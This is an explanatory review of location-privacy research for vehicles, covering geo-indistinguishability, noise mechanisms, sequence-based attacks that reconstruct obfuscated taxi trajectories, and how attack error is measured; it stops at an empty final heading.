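# Machine-learning attacks that recover real vehicle locations from privacy-obfuscated trajectory data

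## How vehicle locations are disguised before they are shared

Location obfuscation is a way to protect drivers' privacy by replacing a vehicle's true position with a randomly chosen one, usually nearby, before it is reported to an online service. The service then receives only a rough position. This can hide the true position reasonably well in a single report, but it may work badly for a drive, which produces a series of reports. Cars keep to roads and can travel only so far between reports, so someone who sees the series can rule out many positions that each report alone would leave open.

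In *Protecting Vehicle Location Privacy with Contextually-Driven Synthetic Location Generation*, Yadav, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of attack on taxi records from Rome. They added noise to every position in 100 trajectories (time-ordered lists of a vehicle's positions) and then tried to recover the real positions. A single-report attack, which estimates each position from its own report alone, missed the taxi by 0.65 km on average. The other kind, sequence attacks, use the whole series together. One used a hidden Markov model, which takes into account how likely a car is to move from one place to the next, and missed by 0.26 km. The team's own sequence attack, VehiTrack, missed by 0.22 km. It uses an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence and carries information from earlier steps to later ones. The older hidden Markov model therefore achieved about nine-tenths of VehiTrack's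 improvement over the single-report attack.

### Why services collect positions

Navigation apps need a car's location to give directions, and ride-hailing platforms need it to find the driver nearest to a passenger. *TrafficAdaptor* (Qiu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) notes that vehicles report to such services at frequent or even regular intervals. Stolen-vehicle recovery and emergency assistance also use location data, according to Mihalascu's *Your Car Knows More About Your Driving Than You Think*. Obfuscation may work for a platform choosing among drivers, which can tolerate an error of a few hundred metres, but not for an ambulance crew, which needs the exact location.

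An observer can often work out a driver's home, workplace and daily routine from trajectory data. Some visits also expose political, religious or health-related facts, as Santos, Cunha and Vilela point out in *Location Privacy Protection through Road Network Adaptability and User Mobility Prediction*. A study covered by Smalley (2026), in *Automakers routinely share personally identifiable connected-car data with third parties, report says*, found that 19 of 21 large carmakers collect customers' private data and share it widely.

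### From a road map to a random report

Most of the work on vehicles begins by reducing the map to a finite list of places. Yadav and colleagues keep only junctions, meaning points where roads cross, fork, join or change direction, and assign any other position to the nearest one. *TrafficAdaptor* divides the roads into short segments instead, but the rest of the procedure is the same.

The obfuscation matrix is a table with one row for each true location and one column for each location the vehicle might report. The entry in row i and column k, written z(i,k), is the probability that a vehicle at location i reports location k. Each row adds up to 1 because the vehicle always reports some location. To choose what to report, the vehicle takes the row for its true location and draws a column at random using the probabilities in that row. In a small example from *TrafficAdaptor*, a vehicle at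 the second of four locations reports the first with probability 0.2, the second with 0.3, the third with 0.4 and the fourth with 0.1, so it is more likely to report the third location than its true one.

The server usually computes the matrix, because the calculation can involve millions of unknowns and needs information about traffic and customers that no single car has. The vehicle then downloads the matrix and makes the draw itself. The server receives the report and has the odds for every junction, but the vehicle does not disclose which row it used.

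### Geo-indistinguishability

A table of arbitrary probabilities guarantees nothing. The usual standard is geo-indistinguishability, which Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Geo-Indistinguishability*, adapted from differential privacy, a guarantee for people whose records are in a database. Two places close together should produce any given report with nearly the same probability, so that the report is little help in telling them apart. For an obfuscation matrix the condition is that, for all true locations i and j and every possible report k,

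z(i,k) ≤ e^(ε·d(i,j)) · z(j,k)

where d(i,j) is the distance between i and j. The number ε is the privacy budget. A smaller ε forces the two probabilities closer together, which takes more noise.

The privacy budget ε is expressed per unit of distance, which is easy to get wrong because 0.1 per metre is the same budget as 100 per kilometre. Andrés and colleagues suggest choosing ε from a radius. In their example, a person in Paris is looking for a restaurant and wants the probability of reporting any given location to differ by a factor of at most 4 between two true positions 200 m apart. That gives ε = ln 4 / 0.2, or about 6.9 per km. For two positions 1 km apart, the same budget allows a factor of 1,024. The guarantee is deliberately looser at long range because a restaurant search is useless if the reported location could be anywhere in the city.

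The condition limits how much a report adds to an attacker's knowledge, but not how much the attacker can conclude in total. Andrés and colleagues describe an attacker who already knows that someone is at an airport but not which one. A noisy report that reveals only the city is then enough to identify the airport, and no useful amount of noise would prevent this. A road map gives an attacker the same kind of prior knowledge. The condition as written also covers only one report, and the protection weakens as more reports arrive.

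The original definition uses straight-line distance for d. Qiu, Squicciarini and colleagues (2020), in *Location Privacy Protection in Vehicle-Based Spatial Crowdsourcing via Geo-Indistinguishability*, measure it along the roads, and *Geo-Graph-Indistinguishability* (2020) defines a variant of the guarantee using shortest paths through the road network. Road distance suits vehicles but gives a weaker guarantee at the same ε. Two points on opposite banks of a river may be 100 m apart in a straight line and 2 km apart by road, so a guarantee based on road distance allows a reported location to reveal much more about which of the two points the vehicle is at.

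### An example with five junctions

A toy case makes the definition easier to check, and it will serve again when the attacks come up. Take a straight road with five junctions, A to E, each 200 m from the next. Let k be the number of junctions between the reported place and the true one, counting in steps, so that neighbours have k = 1. A car reports an inner junction (B, C or D) with probability (1/3)·2^(−k), and an end junction (A or E) with probability (2/3)·2^(−k). The obfuscation matrix is then:

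| True junction | Reports A | Reports B | Reports C | Reports D | Reports E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/24 | 1/24 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| C | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| D | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| E | 1/24 | 1/24 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

Each row sums to 1, as it should. Row A is (16 + 4 + 2 + 1 + 1)/24, row B is (4 + 4 + 2 + 1 + 1)/12, and row C is (1 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 1)/6. Row D is row B reversed, and row E is row A reversed.

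Each column shows the guarantee: the probability of a given report always doubles or halves from one true junction to the next. Neighbouring junctions are 0.2 km apart, so the condition is e^(0.2ε) = 2, which gives ε = ln 2 / 0.2, or about 3.47 per km. Checking neighbours is enough because junctions two steps apart can differ by a factor of at most 2 × 2 = 4, which is exactly what the formula allows at 0.4 km, and the same reasoning applies to longer distances along the road.

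Ghosh, Roughgarden and Sundararajan (2008), in *Universally Utility-Maximizing Privacy Mechanisms*, used noise of this shape, called the geometric mechanism, to disguise database counts. *Utility-Preserving Privacy Mechanisms for Counting Queries* (2019) gives the version with two ends. The doubled probability at A and E comes from imagining an endless road and moving every report beyond A or E back to that junction. If each row were instead rescaled to add up to 1 without the doubling, a report of A would be about 2.45 times as likely from A as from B, and the real budget would be nearly 4.5 per km instead of 3.47.

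### Planar Laplace noise

Planar Laplace noise is the standard way to obtain geo-indistinguishability on an open map. The probability density of reporting a point at distance r from the true position is (ε²/2π)·e^(−εr), so it falls exponentially in every direction. Andrés and colleagues show that a phone can draw such a point with little computation by picking a direction uniformly at random and, independently, a distance from the density ε²·r·e^(−εr). The second density includes the factor r because the area of a ring of fixed width around the true position grows with its radius. The phone then moves the result to the nearest point that it may report.

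The average displacement is 2/ε. With ε = 5 per km, that is 0.4 km, and about one report in twenty lands more than 0.95 km from the true location. Adding ordinary Laplace noise to the east-west and north-south coordinates separately does not satisfy the guarantee at the same ε.

The 0.4 km figure can't be assumed to hold for the Rome experiment, even though Yadav and colleagues label that setting as ε = 5 per km. Their formula for the Laplace benchmark divides each distance by the largest distance in the region, which changes the meaning of the privacy budget ε. The attacks can still be compared with each other because they were all tested against the same noise scheme, but it is less clear how much noise was added to the taxis' positions.

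Another drawback of planar noise for cars is that it doesn't account for streets, so a raw draw can land in a park or a river. Santos and colleagues observe that such points make the service worse and that an attacker may also be able to exploit them.

### Utility loss, and noise that keeps it low

Utility loss is how much worse the service becomes because of the noise. The simplest measure is the average distance between the true and reported locations. For vehicles travelling to a destination, the error in estimated travel distance is a better measure. If c(i,q) is the travel distance from location i to destination q, then reporting k instead of i gives an error of |c(i,q) − c(k,q)|, averaged over the likely destinations.

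The two measures can differ. In the five-junction example, suppose the car is at B and its customer is at C. A report of D is 400 m off but causes no error in travel distance, because D and B are equally far from C. Over all possible reports from B, the average displacement is about 183 m and the average error in travel distance is about 117 m. On real streets, the difference can go the other way. Qiu, Squicciarini and colleagues draw a case in which two candidate reports are equally far from the task in a straight line, but a car at only one of them would need the same detour as the real car. The other report gives a badly wrong estimate of the travel distance.

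This suggests choosing the noise to fit the service. Bordenabe, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2014), in *Optimal Geo-Indistinguishable Mechanisms for Location Privacy*, treat every entry of the obfuscation matrix as an unknown and find the values that minimise the expected loss, subject to the geo-indistinguishability condition and to each row adding up to 1. Both the loss and the conditions are linear in the unknowns, so the problem is a linear program, for which there are well-developed solvers. The loss, but not the privacy guarantee, depends on a prior, meaning the probabilities of the user's possible locations before any report. On GPS records of 86 people in Beijing, with 50 regions as the possible locations, the optimised noise had a clearly lower loss than planar Laplace noise at the same ε.

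The mechanism has a second advantage. If the attacker has the same prior and measures error the way the service measures loss, they cannot, on average, do better than taking a single report at face value. If a better guess existed, the mechanism could have reported it instead and had a lower loss. But Bordenabe and colleagues assume that reports are far enough apart to be independent, which does not hold for a taxi that reports every twenty seconds.

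The program is hard to solve in practice because of its size. With 500 locations there are 250,000 unknowns and, if the program compares every pair of locations for every report, about 125 million conditions. Comparing only neighbours, as in the toy example, greatly reduces the number of conditions, and both Bordenabe and colleagues and the 2020 vehicle study use versions of that shortcut. Oluwole, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DISTA-LP*, still report a limit of around 500 locations for a single machine in their setting. Their method divides the work among the users, and they tested it on the road networks of Rome, New York and London. Because each user's part of the program describes the neighbourhood of a true location, uploading it can leak information about that location, so the method also adds noise to the uploads.

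### What the attacker knows

Most of the vehicle studies assume that the server runs the service properly and does not try to identify anyone, but that an outsider could obtain the reports through a breach. Oluwole and colleagues, among others, assume instead that the server follows the rules but tries to learn what it can from the data. The mathematics of the attack is the same in both cases.

Besides the reports, the attacker has the obfuscation matrix, which is a fair assumption when every participating vehicle downloads it. In the toy example, the matrix's first column shows the attacker that a report of A is sixteen times as likely from A as from E. The attacker also has a record of past traffic and the road map with its speed limits. Yadav and colleagues list road sensors, traffic cameras, mobile apps and government websites as sources of traffic data, and their attacker learns from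 a public collection of taxi trajectories.

The assumption about the traffic record is the most questionable, since it requires the target to drive roughly as the recorded vehicles did. This is nearly guaranteed in the experiments because the targets are taxis from the same datasets. A private car with unusual habits might be harder to follow, though perhaps not if it takes the same route every morning.

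Santos and colleagues separate localisation attacks, which recover places and times, from identity attacks, which link a person to a trace. The attacks on obfuscated trajectories are localisation attacks. They turn a series of noisy positions into a more accurate series, but they do not tell the attacker whose car it is if the trace has no name attached.

Identifying the person behind a trace is a separate problem, and results have been mixed. *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (2018), a survey, describes John Krumm's attempt to infer drivers' home addresses from two months of traces, in which the best method correctly identified 9 of 172 drivers. An error of 0.22 km is still large for that purpose, because many homes can lie within that distance. But an attacker doesn't need a home address to identify someone. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of GPS Trip Data to Trajectory-User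 Linking Attacks* (2025) found a high risk of re-identification for a significant fraction of people in trip data without personal identifiers, even when the attacker had very little outside information. People who often went to places that few others visit were most at risk.

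## What the formal privacy guarantee promises for a whole journey

Geo-indistinguishability limits what a noisy report can reveal, whichever attack someone runs on it. The limit follows from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities given new evidence, and is easiest to see for a single report.

### What one report can add

Write π(i) for the attacker's prior probability that the car is at junction i. After the car reports k, Bayes' rule gives the posterior, which is the attacker's updated probability:

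P(i | k) = π(i)·z(i,k) / Σ π(m)·z(m,k)

The sum runs over all junctions m. It is the same whichever junction the attacker is considering, so it cancels when they compare two of them:

P(i | k) / P(j | k) = [π(i) / π(j)] · [z(i,k) / z(j,k)]

After a report, the attacker's odds between two places i and j are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of two entries in the same column of the obfuscation matrix. Geo-indistinguishability limits that ratio to at most e^(ε·d(i,j)), so one report can't shift the odds by more than this factor, whatever the attacker believed beforehand.

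In the five-junction example, the factor for neighbouring junctions is 2. Suppose the attacker initially considers all five junctions equally likely and the car reports A. The first column of the matrix is in the proportions 16 : 8 : 4 : 2 : 1, so the posterior probability is 16/31 (about 52%) for A and 8/31 (about 26%) for B.

If the attacker knows that roadworks have closed junction A, A's prior probability is zero, so its posterior is too, and B's rises to 8/15, or 53%. A smaller ε would even out the probabilities of the other four junctions but leave A's at zero. A strong habit has a similar effect. If the car is at A on nine mornings out of ten and at B on the tenth, no single report can lower the attacker's probability for A below 82%.

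Andrés and colleagues prove a version of the bound for an attacker who has already narrowed the search. If all the remaining candidate locations lie within a distance D of each other, a report changes the probability of each one by a factor of at most e^(εD). The bound gets tighter as the attacker narrows the search further, but the driver also has less privacy left to protect. Once only two neighbouring junctions remain, the next report can add little to what the attacker already knows.

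*Is Geo-Indistinguishability What You Are Looking for?* (Oya, Troncoso and Pérez-González, 2017) restates the factor as an error rate, which makes the protection easier to judge. An attacker choosing between two equally likely places a distance d apart has at least a 1/(1 + e^(εd)) chance of being wrong. At εd = 1 that is 27%, so the most revealing report possible lets the attacker guess correctly 73% of the time. For neighbours in the five-junction example, such a report lets the attacker guess correctly two-thirds of the time.

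Much stronger protection makes location reports far less accurate. To keep the attacker's success at 60% or less for places 200 m apart, planar Laplace noise has to move reports by 1 km on average, and one report in twenty lands more than 2.3 km away. Oya and colleagues trace the problem to the guarantee's origin in databases, where one person's record barely changes a count of thousands, so a little noise hides it. A location report, however, is entirely about one person. They also found that Gaussian noise with the same average displacement left this attacker with a higher average error at every reasonable level of privacy, although Laplace noise has the advantage of limiting the worst case.

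### From one report to forty

Over a journey, the attacker compares whole paths. If the vehicle draws fresh noise for each report, the probability of the full series is the product of the probabilities of the separate reports. The ratios multiply as well. For two paths that are distances d₁, d₂, …, d_N apart at the N moments of reporting, the odds can change by a factor of at most

e^(ε·(d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N))

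or e^(Nεd) if the paths stay a distance d apart. Only the noise has to be independent for this to hold. The positions can be as closely related as roads and traffic make them, because that knowledge belongs in the prior odds between the two paths.

If one car drives through junctions A, B, C and another through B, C, D, they are one junction apart at every report. Each report can change the odds between the two paths by a factor of up to 2, so three reports can change them by a factor of up to 2³ = 8. If the first car shuttles between A and D while the other stays one junction ahead of it on the map, forty reports can change the odds by a factor of up to 2⁴⁰, about a trillion.

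The factor of 2⁴⁰ is an upper limit, and the usual leak is far smaller. A car at B reports A or B with probability 2/3, and either report doubles the odds of B against C. The other three possible reports halve them. The same probability applies to every pair of neighbours in the example, so each report points towards the true path two times in three and away from it otherwise. After three reports, the evidence favours the wrong path 26% of the time. The leak reaches the full factor of 2⁴⁰ only if all forty reports point towards the true path, which happens about once in 11 million journeys. The most likely outcome is 27 right and 13 wrong, for a net factor of 2¹⁴, or about 16,000.

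That is still a lot of evidence, and the wrong path fits the forty reports better less than 1% of the time. But a real attacker must choose among far more than two paths. The reports can never make the true path look more than twice as likely as one that differs from it at a single report by a single junction. Much of the attacker's remaining uncertainty is between paths this similar. A road map helps because it rules out many of them as routes a car could not have driven.

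Parked cars are the easiest case for an attacker. *Constructing elastic distinguishability metrics for location privacy* (2015) points out that repeated reports from one place will eventually reveal that place with arbitrary accuracy, and that this matters most for homes and workplaces. With planar Laplace noise at ε = 5 per km, averaging forty reports from the same driveway gives an expected error of about 70 m, compared with 400 m for a single report.

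One remedy is to share a single budget among all the reports, but the noise soon becomes impractically large. Dividing a budget of 5 per km equally among forty reports leaves 0.125 per km for each, which displaces each reported location by an average of 16 km. Andrés and colleagues therefore recommend independent noise only for small numbers of points. They expect better results from adding noise to the whole series at once.

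### How movement ties the reports together

The ceiling for a journey applies to complete paths, but a driver may care more about one moment, such as a visit to a clinic. The other reports would reveal nothing about that moment if the car's positions were unrelated from one moment to the next. But if the attacker knows that the car moves exactly one junction to the right each time, all three reports in the example above help locate its starting point, and the factor of 8 applies to that one position.

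*Protecting Locations with Differential Privacy under Temporal Correlations* (Xiao and Xiong, 2014) describes the general case as a hidden Markov model, in which a person moves between true positions with known probabilities and the attacker sees only a noisy report of each position. After each report, the attacker applies the travel probabilities to the posterior to get the prior for the next one. In one example, someone walks from school to a cafeteria and releases three noisy positions on the way. Each looks safe alone, but an attacker who combines all three with the road layout can tell that the person is in the cafeteria. Xiao and Xiong call it "a lost cause" to hide a position among places where the attacker knows the person can't be, and they define their own guarantee over the places that remain probable.

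Cao, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying Differential Privacy under Temporal Correlations*, worked out how fast the leak about one moment can grow. They studied a different setting, in which a trusted server repeatedly publishes noisy counts of the people at each place, with a budget of ε each time. This is the ordinary differential privacy budget, which has no unit of distance. If nobody's movements are predictable, the leak about one person at one moment is at most ε. In a traffic jam where nobody moves, T releases amount to publishing the same data T times, so the leak can reach Tε. Both earlier and later releases can add to the leak, so a position that was fairly safe at the time can become less safe afterwards.

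Between these extremes, the leak often levels off. For a person who moves between two places and stays put with probability 0.8 at each step, the formula in Cao and colleagues gives a limit of about 0.4 for any one moment when ε = 0.1, however long the series runs. Some patterns of movement have no limit. This happens, for example, when two places have no possible previous position in common, because what the attacker has learned about the past then carries over in full. A road map has many such pairs, so the levelling-off may offer drivers less reassurance than it first seems to.

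In their simulations with artificial movement patterns, stronger noise mostly slowed the growth of the leak. The leak rose noticeably for about 8 releases at ε = 1 and for about 80 at ε = 0.1, but under strong correlation it ended up not much lower at ε = 0.1. The limit for the whole series stays at Tε regardless of correlation, but correlation lets evidence from the whole series bear on a single moment.

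### Reporting less often

Mendes, Cunha and Vilela (2020), in *Impact of Frequency of Location Reports on the Privacy Level of Geo-indistinguishability*, tested whether sending fewer location reports improves privacy. They added planar Laplace noise to 63 taxi trajectories from San Francisco and 123 from Porto, with intervals of one to ten minutes between reports. Their attack used map-matching, a technique from satellite navigation that fits a series of inaccurate positions to a connected route. They scored the attack by how much of the true route it recovered and how much of its guessed route was correct.

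The score fell as the interval between reports grew, and extra noise made the most difference when reports were frequent. For the San Francisco taxis, however, the average distance between the guessed and true positions at the moments of reporting hardly changed with the interval. The most likely explanation is that less frequent reports leave longer gaps for the attacker to fill in, while each reported position stays about as exposed as before. The attack did somewhat worse in San Francisco, which the team attributed to the city's regular grid, where many routes between two points are equally short.

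These tests used light noise, with budgets from 16 to 128 per km, or average displacements from 125 m down to 16 m. They provide little evidence about a scheme that moves reports by 0.4 km.

For longer intervals, from eight minutes to fifteen days, Mendes and colleagues used GPS records of people in Beijing and again found that the interval made almost no difference to the error. They concluded that reports sent only now and then can count as independent. The evidence for this is weak because, as the team acknowledges, the attacks ignored the order and timing of the reports, so they could hardly have shown an effect. However, one attack learned each person's habits from their noisy reports, and at most intervals it beat an attack that had a profile built from the test data itself. Reports sent days apart can evidently still help an attacker if the person keeps going to the same places.

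### Does tracking break the guarantee?

An attack that recovers a car's route from reports that satisfy geo-indistinguishability does not break the mathematical guarantee. The attack is a calculation on the reports and on outside knowledge, and the guarantee's bound on the odds covers every such calculation, including one by a neural network. In *Reconstruction Attack on Differential Private Trajectory Protection Mechanisms*, Buchholz, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022) say that their LSTM attack targets particular ways of adding noise and exposes no flaw in differential privacy itself. They blame noise that ignores what real journeys look like and produces routes in which cars leave the road or ships cross land.

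A fuller defence is that such privacy guarantees were never meant to stop people drawing conclusions from public regularities. Andrés and colleagues recall a well-known example from the early work on differential privacy. Someone knows that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. If a statistics office publishes that average, even with noise, this person learns her height, and would have learned it even if she had never been in the data. Road maps and traffic patterns are similarly public, and adding noise to one driver's locations can't hide them. Other approaches can't guarantee privacy against every possible prior either, as the airport example illustrated.

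The best-known challenge to this view came in 2011 from Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala, who argued that no definition can deliver both privacy and useful data without assumptions about how the data were generated. For instance, a person's presence in a social network can lead their friends to befriend each other, so deleting that person's record still leaves traces of them. In *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*, a lecture on this work, Machanavajjhala (2012) presents correlations as a reason to design privacy definitions for particular domains.

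Vehicles look like such a domain. Yadav and colleagues call geo-indistinguishability "context-free" because its definition ignores roads and traffic. In their experiments, an attacker who considered them could rule out about 82% of locations on average. The critics' strongest argument is that drivers want to keep people from finding out where they have been, and the guarantee doesn't ensure this because it can hold in full while an attacker follows the car across town.

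The Terry Gross example also fits vehicles less well than it seems to. Her height leaked through other women's data, so staying out of the dataset would not have protected her. But a car's route leaks largely through the driver's own earlier and later reports. Traffic records from other cars show how taxis move around Rome, but not that a particular taxi was near a certain junction at ten past nine. Without that taxi's reports, the attacker could only guess that it was somewhere within a large part of the city. The argument that the harm would have happened anyway therefore applies to what the attacker learns about the roads, but not to the tracking of the taxi.

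Defenders can correctly answer that the ceiling for the whole journey already counts every report, so the dispute is partly about labelling. The five-junction scheme has a budget of 3.47 per km for each report, but about 139 per km for a journey with forty reports. A service that quotes only the first number misleads drivers about their protection, even though what it says is correct. The critics seem to have the better case on this point, although it is still wrong to call the guarantee "broken".

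Writing correlations into the definition of privacy is hard. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a thesis on differential privacy, examines one attempt, which counts a release as private if someone could imitate it without using a given person's record. If the data contain a copy of every record, the imitator can use the copy, so publishing everything unchanged passes the test.

Min, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose a more modest change in *Road Network-Aware Personalized Trajectory Protection with Differential Privacy under Spatiotemporal Correlations*. They keep geo-indistinguishability but add a minimum for the attacker's expected error because, they argue, geo-indistinguishability can't show how close the attacker's guess comes to the true position. Geo-indistinguishability's bound on the odds holds for every prior, but an expected error can only be calculated for a particular prior,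 so the minimum may fail against an attacker who knows more than the designers assumed.

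## How an attack's success is measured

Min and colleagues set their minimum for expected inference error (EIE), the average distance between the attacker's estimate and the true location. EIE is now the usual score for a location attack, and a higher value means more privacy. Papers also call it adversary error, expected estimation error or average error.

### Where the measure comes from

Shokri, Theodorakopoulos and colleagues (2011), in *Quantifying Location Privacy*, proposed the measure because researchers were scoring their defences in incompatible ways. They distinguished an attack's accuracy (how closely the attacker has calculated the posterior), certainty (how strongly the posterior favours one answer) and correctness (how close the answer comes to the truth). If a driver makes an unusual trip, an attacker can calculate the posterior perfectly, be almost sure of the usual route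 and still be wrong. Shokri and colleagues argued that only correctness measures the driver's privacy.

The measure was tested on 20 vehicles in San Francisco, using one position every five minutes for eight hours and a map divided into 40 regions. An error counted as 0 for the right region and 1 for any other, so the score was the probability of naming the wrong region. It was compared with two older scores: entropy, which measures how evenly the attacker's probabilities are spread, and k-anonymity, which counts the people a user could be confused with. Cases with an entropy score of 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, had error probabilities from 0.6 to 1. K-anonymity did worse, overstating privacy in some cases and understating it in others.

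Their formula takes the distance from the true location x to every place the attacker still considers possible, weighted by the posterior after a report k:

Σᵢ P(i | k)·d(i, x)

A year later, Shokri, Theodorakopoulos and colleagues (2012), in *Protecting Location Privacy*, instead had the attacker settle on the single guess g with the smallest expected error. Averaged over all reports, this gives

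EIE = Σₖ min over g of [ Σᵢ π(i)·z(i,k)·d(g, i) ]

As before, π(i) is the prior and z(i,k) is an entry of the obfuscation matrix. Their product is the probability that the car is at i and reports k, so common combinations get more weight than rare ones.

### The attacker's best guess

In the five-junction example, suppose the attacker initially considers all the junctions equally likely and the car reports D. The posterior for A to E is then 1/19, 2/19, 4/19, 8/19 and 4/19. An attacker who guesses D misses by 600 m if the car is at A, by 400 m if it is at B and by 200 m if it is at C or E. The expected error is

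(1·600 + 2·400 + 4·200 + 8·0 + 4·200) / 19 = 3,000 / 19 ≈ 158 m

The next-best guess, C, has an expected error of 211 m. The same calculation for all five possible reports gives an overall EIE of 163 m. Without a report, the attacker's best guess would be C, in the middle of the road, with an average error of 240 m.

Here the best guess is also the most probable junction, but the two can differ. Suppose the posterior were 40% for A, 30% for D and 30% for E. Guessing A, the most probable junction, gives an expected error of 420 m because there is a 60% chance that the car is at D or E, toward the far end of the road, while guessing D gives 300 m. On a straight road the best guess is the median, the point with no more than half of the probability on either side.

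The best guess also depends on how the study counts errors. An attacker who only gets credit for the exact junction should still guess A. If the score is the squared distance from the true position, the best guess is the mean position, which is 420 m from A and close to C, where the car can't be. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Oya, Troncoso and Pérez-González, 2017) gives the equivalent rules for an open map, where the mean minimises squared error and a two-dimensional version of the median minimises distance.

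The two formulas from Shokri and colleagues can also give different scores for the same knowledge. The 2011 version in effect scores an attacker who draws a guess at random from the posterior. After a report of D, this attacker would miss by 233 m on average, compared with 158 m for one who always picks the best guess. Shokri and colleagues' optimal attack similarly beat an ordinary Bayesian one in tests on real location traces. An EIE is therefore hard to interpret unless the study describes how the attacker turns probabilities into a guess.

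### What a measured error shows

In an experiment, researchers run the attack on trajectories whose true positions they know and average the distance between the estimated and true positions. If the average error is 300 m, the noise gave those drivers at most 300 m of privacy by this measure, since someone may build a better attack. The formal guarantee, geo-indistinguishability, limits how accurate any attack can be. Oya and colleagues used it to derive the lowest error rate that any attacker can achieve when choosing between two equally likely places. The best possible attack performs somewhere between the tested attack and this theoretical limit, and the gap between them can be wide.

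The result also depends heavily on the attacker's prior. The driver from the last section is at A on nine mornings out of ten and at B on the tenth. An attacker who doesn't know this and takes each report at face value misses by about 131 m. One who knows the habit always guesses A and misses by only 20 m on average. Shokri and colleagues criticised earlier evaluations for overstating the protection by ignoring what attackers may know about a user's habits and about the noise.

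But the attacker who misses by 20 m has gained nothing from the reports, because they would guess A every morning and miss by the same 20 m even if the car reported nothing. A low EIE therefore does not by itself show that noisy reports leak information. To show a leak, a study also needs to give the error of an attacker who has the prior but no reports.

An attack's score also depends on the size of the map's grid cells and on whether the study measures distance along the roads or in a straight line. With a coarse grid, an attacker can pick the right cell and still be a kilometre from the vehicle, while a fine grid makes exact hits rare.

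The result also depends on the sampling rate, because reports sent close together reveal more about one another. An error measured on taxis that report every twenty seconds may therefore not hold for a car that reports every ten minutes.

A defence can look better than it is when the attack used to test it doesn't suit the sampling rate. Santos and colleagues tested their defences on GPS traces with a position every 30 seconds, but used the optimal attack from 2012, which treats each report separately. The errors they measured are valid for that attack, but one that uses the sequence of reports could well do better. They leave tests of whole trajectories to future work.

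### Estimating the best possible attacker

For one report and a known matrix, anyone can calculate the optimal attacker's error directly, as in the five-junction example, but real systems are often too complicated for this. Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019), in *F-BLEAU*, point out that roads, lakes and shops can change what an attacker can infer in ways that nobody can work out formally. They instead treat the system as a black box. They run it many times on known locations, train a model to guess the location from the output, and estimate the optimal attacker's error from the model's error on fresh examples.

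The optimum here is the Bayes risk, the smallest probability of a wrong guess that any attacker can achieve:

R* = 1 − Σₖ maxᵢ π(i)·z(i,k)

For the five-junction matrix with a uniform prior, the best attacker's error rate is 53%. The attacker names the right junction 47% of the time, compared with 20% for a blind guess.

The method relies on a class of learning rules whose error approaches the Bayes risk for any system as the number of examples grows. One such rule finds the training reports closest to a new report and picks the most common true location among them. The number of reports it uses has to grow with the training set, but more slowly. Counting how often each location produces each report also works, given enough examples, if the number of possible reports is finite. It fails for planar Laplace noise, which almost never produces the same point twice.

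Cherubin and colleagues tested the voting rule on check-ins from a 3 km square of San Francisco, divided into 400 cells, where they could also calculate the true risk. With the lightest planar Laplace noise, the estimated risk came within 5% of the true value after about 20,000 training examples. With the two heavier noise levels, it came within 10% but never within 5%, even with up to 75,000 examples.

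The remaining error tended to make the noise look safer than it was. Under the heaviest noise, the best possible attacker would guess correctly about 4.0 times as often with a report as from the prior alone, but the learned attacker managed only 3.5 times. Under the lightest noise, the figures were 8.0 and 7.8. A trained attack can't beat the optimum except by luck in the test sample, so too little training data usually leads to an overestimate of privacy.

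This approach is harder to apply to a drive. Forty reports contain forty noisy positions, so close matches in the training data become rare and a voting rule would need far more examples. An LSTM can make better use of the order of the reports, but Cherubin and colleagues left neural networks to future work, and a guarantee about unlimited data is of little help in judging a network trained on a few thousand trips. They also don't prove how fast the estimates improve, and their method gives no margin of error. They recommend trying several rules because none is fastest for every system. Their version counts every wrong cell equally, whereas EIE depends on how far away the guess is.

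### Percentages and their baselines

Many papers report how much an attack reduces an error, which is only meaningful if the reader knows what the error was before. Three invented studies show the difficulty:

| Study | Average error of the noisy reports | Average error of an older attack | Average error of the new attack | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 m | not tested | 400 m | 60% below the noisy reports |
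| 2 | 1,000 m | 500 m | 200 m | 60% below the older attack |
| 3 | 10,000 m | not tested | 4,000 m | 60% below the noisy reports |

All three headlines are correct, but the attacker in the second study gets twice as close to the vehicle's real location as the attacker in the first, and the attacker in the third is still 4 km away. The second attack's reduction would be 80% if the noisy reports were used as the baseline.

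The published figures differ in the same way. Buchholz and colleagues compare their reconstructed trajectories with the noisy ones and report reductions of more than 60% in several settings. Qiu and colleagues report an EIE 62.65% lower than that of earlier attacks that already accounted for how successive positions are related. Because the baselines differ, the similar percentages don't show that the attacks are equally good.

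Heavier noise can also make an attack look more impressive, because there is more error to remove. In the tests by Buchholz and colleagues with simple Laplace noise, the reduction in error grew from about 30% under the lightest noise to over 98% under the heaviest. This happened because stronger noise moved the recorded locations so far from the real ones that even a rough idea of where taxis drive would remove most of the error, not because the taxis became easier to find.

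An attack's measured success also depends on how results are averaged. If an attack cuts the error on one trajectory from 100 m to 10 m and on another from 1,000 m to 900 m, the average of the two percentage reductions is 50%, but the total error falls by only 17%.

Buchholz and colleagues also use the Hausdorff distance, which compares the shapes of two trajectories. It is the largest distance from any point on either trajectory to the nearest point on the other. The measure ignores time, so if a car drives from A to E and the attacker believes it drove from E to A, the Hausdorff distance is zero, although the guessed position is wrong by an average of 480 m over the five junctions. Such a guess may be enough to show which roads someone uses, but not where they were at a given time.

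Their third measure compares areas of activity. It takes the convex hull of each trajectory, which is the smallest shape without dents that encloses it, and divides the area the two hulls share by the total area they cover. The result, the Jaccard index, ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. In one test it grew by a factor of 430,573, which is possible only if there was almost no overlap at first. A high overlap can also be uninformative, since two taxis that work all over a city will have similar areas of activity even if they never take the same street.

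### What an average can hide

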